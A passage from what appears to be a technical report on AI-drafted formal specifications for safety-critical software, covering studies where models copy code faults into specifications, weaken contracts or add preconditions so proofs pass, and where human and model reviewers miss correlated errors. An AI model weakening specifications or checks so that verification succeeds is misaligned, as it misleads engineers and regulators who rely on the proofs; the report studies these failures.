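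DeepSeek-R1 interpreted an unclear instruction in a defensible way. "Write a specification for this program" can mean either "describe what it does" or "state what it should do", and for a program that works the two are the same. This part of the problem should be easy to fix. The user can specify which meaning they intend and ask the model to list every place where the code and the requirement seem to disagree. But Wang and colleagues did ask for a specification that would check the program against its requirement, and some of the resulting specifications still copied errors from the code.

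### Weak contracts for correct programs

Three other studies show how often a model specifies too little or too much, but because they use correct programs, they can't show whether it copies faults.

For *Spec-Harness*, Misu, Lopes and colleagues (2026) collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed a verifier, most of them from six LLMs. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition, and more than half of that group were the original program with no annotations. To grade the rest, Misu and colleagues took inputs with known right answers, altered the answers, and used the verifier to check whether the specification ruled out the altered ones. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three-quarters of the right answers and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones.

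Most of those models are old, but the study also includes a recent coding agent, Codex with gpt-6.1-sol. With only the verifier for feedback, its specifications passed the verifier on 74% of the harder set of 120 methods and met the three-quarters standard on 25%. When the agent could also see scores from a separate set of tests, 69% passed and 41% met the standard, so feedback about strength works better than feedback about proof alone. But the expected answers in these tests come from running the program. If the program were faulty, the agent would score higher by describing the fault exactly. This feedback can therefore improve weak specifications, but it could worsen those that copy errors from the code.

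Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, tested three models from 2024 and 2025 on 303 C functions. VeriFast verifies programs that manage memory through pointers, and it needs many detailed annotations. The models produced 2,727 annotated versions of the functions, of which 31.4% passed. Fan and colleagues compared each contract (the precondition and postcondition) with the one in the input and found that the models had weakened 116. Of these, 114 came from the 909 cases where the input described the behaviour in English, and two came from the 1,818 cases where it contained a formal contract. The two people who judged the contracts often disagreed at first (kappa was 0.38), mainly because the English was ambiguous, but the gap between 114 and two is too large for that to matter much.

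Part of the explanation is trivial, since a model that receives a contract only has to leave it alone. A team could still make use of this by writing the contract from the requirement, having someone approve it, and letting the model see the code only to add invariants. An automated check could then reject any output in which the contract has changed. The check would also have to compare the code, because a proof about an altered program doesn't apply to the one that the customer runs. In the VeriFast study, 9% of the outputs altered the program's behaviour or broke it. In the Java study, 5.6% of the verified specifications came with code that the model had changed in some way, if only by renaming a class.

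The third study, *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant. It gave six models 164 short programming tasks, each with a description and correct code. A specification counted as a candidate if an LLM could prove that it accepts every right answer in a large test set and couldn't prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, produced candidates for 28% of the tasks. That figure is a weaker measure of the model's ability than it seems, because specifications written by human experts reached only 30% under the same procedure and most of the losses came from the prover.

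In one of the failures, the specification is too strict. The task is to return the first of the longest strings in a list. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiles and looks reasonable. It requires every occurrence of the returned string to be at or before the position of every string of maximum length. For the list "a", "a", the right answer is "a". But "a" appears at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires that 1 ≤ 0, and no program can satisfy it on this list.

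An error like this is fairly safe at first, because the proof fails on correct code and somebody looks into it. It becomes dangerous inside a repair loop, where adding the precondition that the list has no repeated strings would remove the contradiction. The proof could then succeed without covering lists with duplicates. Running the specification on one list with a duplicate would reveal the error with much less effort than a proof attempt.

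### From contest problems to control software

The contest programs average 33 lines, and their descriptions are more detailed and less ambiguous than most industrial requirements. Requirements for a pump or a train leave out more details, and a model that is given the code is likely to fill them in from it. Specifications that copy errors from the code would therefore probably be more common in control software than in the contest results, at least with the same models.

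Other limits suggest that the results may overstate the problem. Stronger models than GPT-5.5 now exist, people can switch reasoning on, and a prompt can warn about bugs. The fall in false acceptances from 16.9% to 4.5% between two models of the same generation suggests that the rate could drop quickly. There are no figures yet for how much of the remaining misled share these changes would remove.

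There is also no comparable experiment on safety-critical code. In the nearest one, reported in *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o wrote embedded modules for vehicles, and a verifier checked the code against contracts that already existed. Those contracts couldn't copy errors from the code, so the experiment can't measure how often copying would occur when the code comes first, as it does for the large amount of control software already in use. A direct test would give a model the requirements and old versions of such software with known faults, have it write the specifications, and count how many faults the proof fails to catch.

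### Older tools and human habits

Tools derived specifications from programs long before LLMs. Daikon observes a program as it runs and reports patterns in the values. In the Java study, a typical Daikon result for an absolute-value function was that if the input is one of three observed numbers, the output is one of three observed answers. Houdini generates many candidate annotations from templates and deletes those that the verifier refutes. Its specifications passed the verifier more often than those from any LLM prompt tested. But a verifier never refutes a precondition, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. In 91% of Houdini's verified specifications with a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input, so optimising for a successful proof had produced an empty specification.

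Tests have also copied errors from code. A regression test records what a program does now so that later changes to that behaviour are noticed, and older test generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop treat the current behaviour as correct. People do something similar when they write a manual from finished software or, as in the Cambrian safety case, borrow evidence from another project.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often LLM-written tests copy errors from the code. They planted faults in 145 past changes to three large Python projects, keeping only faults that the projects' own tests missed, and had an LLM write tests for the faulty code. Between 8% and 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Another 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it.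 Of the tests that enforced a fault, 83% to 91% still did so after several later changes to the project.

According to Charoosaei and colleagues, a developer whose new test fails investigates whether the code or the test is wrong, while the usual LLM tools repair or discard the test. This difference is plausible, but neither they nor Wang and colleagues had people do the same task, so nobody knows how often a hurried engineer with the requirement and a faulty program would also copy the fault. It is clearer that a model can write specifications for an entire codebase in the time an engineer needs for a few functions, and that a specification with a proof behind it looks more authoritative than a comment or a test.

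That authority matters most when someone corrects the program. Suppose an engineer changes the pump's alarm threshold from 4,000 mL to 400 mL. The formula copied from the faulty code requires an alarm above 4,000 mL. The corrected pump still sounds an alarm above that volume, so the proof succeeds and the wrong formula remains in the specification. If the model had also copied the rule for when the alarm must stay off, the corrected pump would violate it at 401 mL, and the verifier would report the correction as an error.

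## Why reviews and independent checks miss specification errors

If a specification copies an error from the code, the proof still succeeds, so only a reviewer can catch the error. In most proposals for AI-drafted specifications, that reviewer is an engineer, a second model or both. Researchers have tested both kinds of reviewer, and people do worse than many engineers would guess.

### How accurately people judge formal specifications

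Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a simple game of capture the flag on a grid. Each participant saw 30 maps, each with a specification in signal temporal logic, and had to decide whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan that satisfied it would win the game. The other possible answers were that no plan could satisfy it, or that some plan could satisfy it and still lose. Participants got 45% right on average. Half the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

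Participants did much better on valid specifications than on those that allowed a loss, which they usually got wrong. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Neither translating the symbols into English nor showing the specification as a decision tree significantly improved the scores. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

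Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this by making people work through examples. Two of their three groups had to draw three winning paths before calling a specification valid, or one losing path before calling it invalid. For one of those groups, a program also checked that the paths satisfied the specification. The 55 participants averaged 65% correct, but with only two possible answers now, guessing would have given 50%. The groups didn't differ significantly, though with so few people the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Three winning paths are also weak evidence that a specification is valid, since a fourth path that satisfies it might lose.

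Reviewers miss specification errors partly because the logic itself is hard to read. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested students and 29 researchers on linear temporal logic, which all of them had met before. When they translated formulas into English, 23–24% of the students' answers and 15% of the researchers' were wrong. When they translated English into formulas, 47% and 28% were wrong. A common mistake concerned "until". In this logic, "the alarm sounds until the nurse responds" also requires that the nurse eventually respond. Many students and a few of the researchers overlooked this requirement. A reviewer who makes the same mistake can approve the formula without noticing that it assumes the nurse will respond.

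These figures give some support to having a model write the formulas and a person read them, because people make fewer mistakes reading formulas than writing them. But the reader has to find the model's mistakes, which is a different task from translating a formula.

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports the closest test of that task. In the experiment, 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, judged postconditions that older OpenAI models had written for short functions. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 for both. One function returns the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the correct output is [1], but the incorrect postcondition compares it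 with [1, 1] and rejects it. Only 10% of the participants who saw this postcondition judged it incorrect.

Suppose 20 of 100 AI-drafted postconditions are wrong. Reviewers with these scores would reject about 21 of the 80 correct ones and accept about 10 of the 20 wrong ones. The share of wrong postconditions would fall only from 20% among the drafts to about 15% among those accepted.

The participants spent about two minutes on each question, and an engineer who had a week and was legally responsible for the answer might do better. But more experience may not be enough, because neither years of programming nor practice at writing assertions predicted accuracy.

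Kaufman and Murali counted a postcondition as incorrect only if it rejected some right answer, so the evidence on weak postconditions, which are more dangerous, is indirect. Participants rated how completely each postcondition covered its function, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the number of bugs it could detect (a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect).

### Explanations, ratings and expert review

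Newcomb and Ochoa had their models explain each formula in English so that non-experts could judge it, and also discuss a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Kaufman and Murali expected explanations to help too, but found no overall benefit. Explanations that left out one of the postcondition's conditions were worse than exact ones, and they made people more confident than no explanation did.

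Some evidence points the other way. In *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026), 25 practitioners reviewed requirements that a tool had derived from regulations. The rate at which they identified concerns rose from 40% to 59% after they read plain-language explanations, but this was also their second look, and a concern isn't necessarily an error. Still, the two results are compatible, because explaining a legal term such as "undue delay" gives the reader new information, whereas paraphrasing a formula only restates it.

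Ratings of specifications look more encouraging. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), people rated specifications that LLMs had written from food-safety law as mostly or fully complete in 94% of 120 ratings. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 students rated generated specifications about as highly as the reference ones. But a reader who doesn't notice that something is missing will give a high rating for completeness, so these ratings can't show how many errors a reviewer would find.

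Careful expert review does find errors that other checks miss. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 Lean specifications that models had written from programming problems, all of which had passed test cases and LLM judges. A manual review of every component found errors in 21 of them, and proofs that the reference programs met the specifications exposed one more. Each specification stated its postcondition in two forms, one for proofs and one for running tests. In nine cases both forms contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that the two agreed would still succeed.

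### Programs that failed together

Aerospace engineers hoped to avoid shared misunderstandings with N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and the system uses the majority answer. If two versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on only one input in a million.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification and were told not to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

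Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, roughly ten times the 127 or so cases that their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0° or 180°, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles.

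*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the joint failures to two causes. Sometimes the programmers had made equivalent mistakes, because part of the problem was hard for everyone. In other cases the mistakes looked different but caused failures on the same inputs, because those inputs were special cases that several parts of the program handled badly. Comparing only the programs' faults would therefore understate how often the programs fail together.

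Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. In a million test inputs, there were 429 on which two or more programs failed together, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. The ratio of observed to expected joint failures, about 3.7, is lower than for the students, but it depends heavily on which programs are included, and among the Pascal programs alone it was 155.

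Most of the agents' failures came from one geometry problem. The specification requires checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program must find the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is far too large when the points are nearly in a line. Using a different language or another company's agent did not reliably prevent this mistake.

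Ron and colleagues traced some other failures to an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles. Knight and Leveson had rewritten that specification after an earlier experiment revealed ambiguities, and they believed it caused none of the common faults they found. If Ron and colleagues are right, the specification could still be read in two ways forty years later, even though experts had already corrected it.

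Voting helped even though the failures were correlated. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three failed on 131. A second or third version is worth having, but engineers writing a safety case can't multiply the failure rates as if the failures were independent.

### Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors

The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose two people each miss 10% of the errors in a specification. If their misses are independent, 1% of the errors (0.1 × 0.1) get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 10% get past both, and the second review adds nothing.

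A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that 90% of errors are easy and 10% are hard, and that the reviewers work alone and never talk to each other:

| Errors | Share of all errors | One reviewer misses | Both reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Each reviewer still misses 10% of errors overall, but the two together miss nearly 7%, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent. A third reviewer would lower that only to 5.5%, compared with an expected 0.1%, because almost all the remaining errors are hard to catch.

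Keeping the reviewers apart wouldn't help, because the same errors are hard for all of them to find. In specifications, the obvious example is a missing requirement. If the document never mentions a failed sensor, the second reader has no better clue than the first.

### Correlated errors between language models

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore share a larger proportion of their remaining mistakes.

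The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and some questions may be faulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) accounted for the models' preferences among the options and still found signs of shared errors between OpenAI and Anthropic models. However, there were only 12 questions that both got wrong, and the result wasn't statistically significant.

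Code is closer to specifications. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. The programs most often failed together on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Boundary errors in requirements, like the two air limits that both seemed to apply at 200 mL/min, involve the same kind of input.

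That is another reason to sample several models when looking for ambiguity. Asking a model to judge its own work has similar limits. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex judged specifications it had written. It accepted 49 of the 191 that test cases had shown to be wrong, or 26% (95% interval 20% to 32%), and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment did worse, though the tasks differ. The test cases exposed the 49 errors because they didn't depend on the model's reading of the problem.

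Reviews can also miss an error when the team decides by majority vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, below the best single model's 90.5%, yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The majority often outvoted a model that had the right answer. A team reviewing a specification can instead refer every objection to an engineer, which produces more false alarms but keeps a correct objection that only one reviewer raised.

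A person and a model may make a more varied pair than two models. Yang and colleagues found limited overlap between the problems covered by the 50 human-written specifications that passed their checks and those covered by the 59 from LLMs that passed. Their prover caused many of the failures, so the limited overlap may partly reflect which style of specification is easier to prove.

### Checks that draw on other knowledge

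If reviewers miss the same errors because they read the same document, a check that uses information from outside that document is better. The table compares five such checks.

| Check | What it adds | Errors it can reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Ways the system could cause harm | Missing safety requirements, false assumptions, safety requirements lost between documents | Causes that depend on design details |
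| Simulation with real hardware | How the equipment actually behaves | False assumptions about equipment, mismatches between teams' documents | Conditions that nobody simulates |
| Off-nominal testing | How the system behaves with faults and strange inputs | Missing requirements, false assumptions | Someone must recognise the behaviour as wrong |
| Seeded faults | Whether a proof or reviewer detects known errors | Weak specifications, careless review | Errors that nobody thought to plant |
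| Concrete scenarios for experts | What operators and users need | Ambiguous, weak and misled specifications, some missing requirements | Situations that the model of the system can't represent |

Hazard analysis starts from the harm a system could cause, so it can expose a gap in the requirements even when they contain no clue to it. But someone still has to find out which causes of that harm the design allows, as with the Qantas aircraft.

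Testing on real hardware matters because a simulator usually contains the same assumptions as the specification. The simulations for Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX each left out the component or fault that was later involved in the accidents.

Off-nominal testing departs from normal operation. Testers disconnect a sensor, send values out of order, or press a button too early, as the engineer who found the Mars Polar Lander fault did. This can reveal missing requirements because the software has to do something even when no document specifies the response. But an automatic test needs a rule for what counts as failure. If that rule comes from the same incomplete specification, a pump that keeps running after its sensor fails will pass the test, even though a nurse watching it would object.

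Engineers can test for weak specifications by seeding faults in the program and checking whether the proof fails. This works badly for specifications that state the wrong requirement. If the pump's limit should be 400 mL but its code and specification both set it at 4,000 mL, changing the code's limit to 5,000 mL makes the proof fail. The specification then looks strong, although its limit is ten times too high.

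The other use is to plant errors in the specification and count how many the reviewers find. The result is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. In the example with easy and hard errors, a single reviewer catches 98% of the easy ones. A team that plants only easy errors would conclude that 2% of the real errors remain, when the true figure is 10%.

### Showing experts what a specification allows

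Concrete scenarios may be the most promising check for AI-drafted specifications, because people are much better at judging one behaviour than a whole formula. In *Little Tricky Logic*, the researchers also answered 116 questions about whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula, and only four answers (3%) revealed a misconception. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by luck, but 3% is still far below 15% and 28%.

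An expert doesn't need to see the formula. For the infusion pump, a program could show a nurse this timeline: a bolus is running, the volume sensor fails after three minutes, the pump continues and no alarm sounds. The nurse would only have to say whether that is acceptable. A pilot could have judged the Warsaw case the same way.

Such a program also has to choose which scenarios to show, since an expert may have the patience for 20 but not for 2,000. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) describes a program that keeps a set of rival formulas and presents a sequence of events that some of them allow and others forbid. Each answer about whether the sequence should be allowed eliminates some of the formulas. The paper's tests use small formulas, some with only three variables. Siu and colleagues recommend research on similar methods, including showing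 people example behaviours and having them choose between several specifications. Hurley and colleagues instead had participants invent their own examples, and the participants may never have thought of the ones that mattered.

Asking questions after translation is useful even if the requirement was clear. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) points out that a well-defined requirement can still produce a wrong formula, and proposes that users without training in temporal logic give feedback on the meaning of the finished specification.

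However, scenarios from a solver can contain only what the specification represents. If the specification has no variable for a failed sensor, the nurse will never see a timeline in which a sensor fails. Some scenarios should therefore come from hazard analyses, accident reports and the experts' own experience. An expert can also be wrong about an unfamiliar situation, as Airbus's engineers were about spikes in the A330's sensor data.

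### What the standards require

DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, requires reviewers to check that the software's high-level requirements comply with the system requirements and are accurate, consistent and verifiable. If developers add a requirement that doesn't trace to a higher one, they must pass it to the people responsible for the system safety assessment. Checking that the system requirements themselves are right falls mainly under a companion standard, ARP4754. DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, lets a project replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis, but the project must describe and justify the assumptions behind each analysis, which would include any preconditions written by an LLM.

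IEC 62304, for medical device software, requires manufacturers to verify that software requirements are consistent and unambiguous and that they implement the system requirements and risk controls. Validation of the finished device falls under other rules. The European rail standard EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, gives verification and validation their own roles, separate from development.

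These standards rely mainly on review. Under DO-178C, a tool needs formal qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. An LLM that drafts requirements therefore needs no qualification as long as people review the drafts properly. DO-178C counts a check as independent if someone other than the developer carries it out, and a tool can stand in for that person. It does not specify how different a checking model must be from the one that wrote the requirement, so a check could count as independent even if both models make the same mistakes.

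Regulators have said much more about AI that runs inside a product than about AI that drafts a product's requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper covers machine-learning applications in aviation, and the FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 covers AI-enabled functions in medical devices. Neither includes a procedure for validating requirements that an LLM wrote for conventional software. However, since February 2026 the FDA's quality-system regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems. That general rule arguably covers an LLM that drafts requirements, but a manufacturer could try to satisfy it by pointing out that an engineer reviews every draft.
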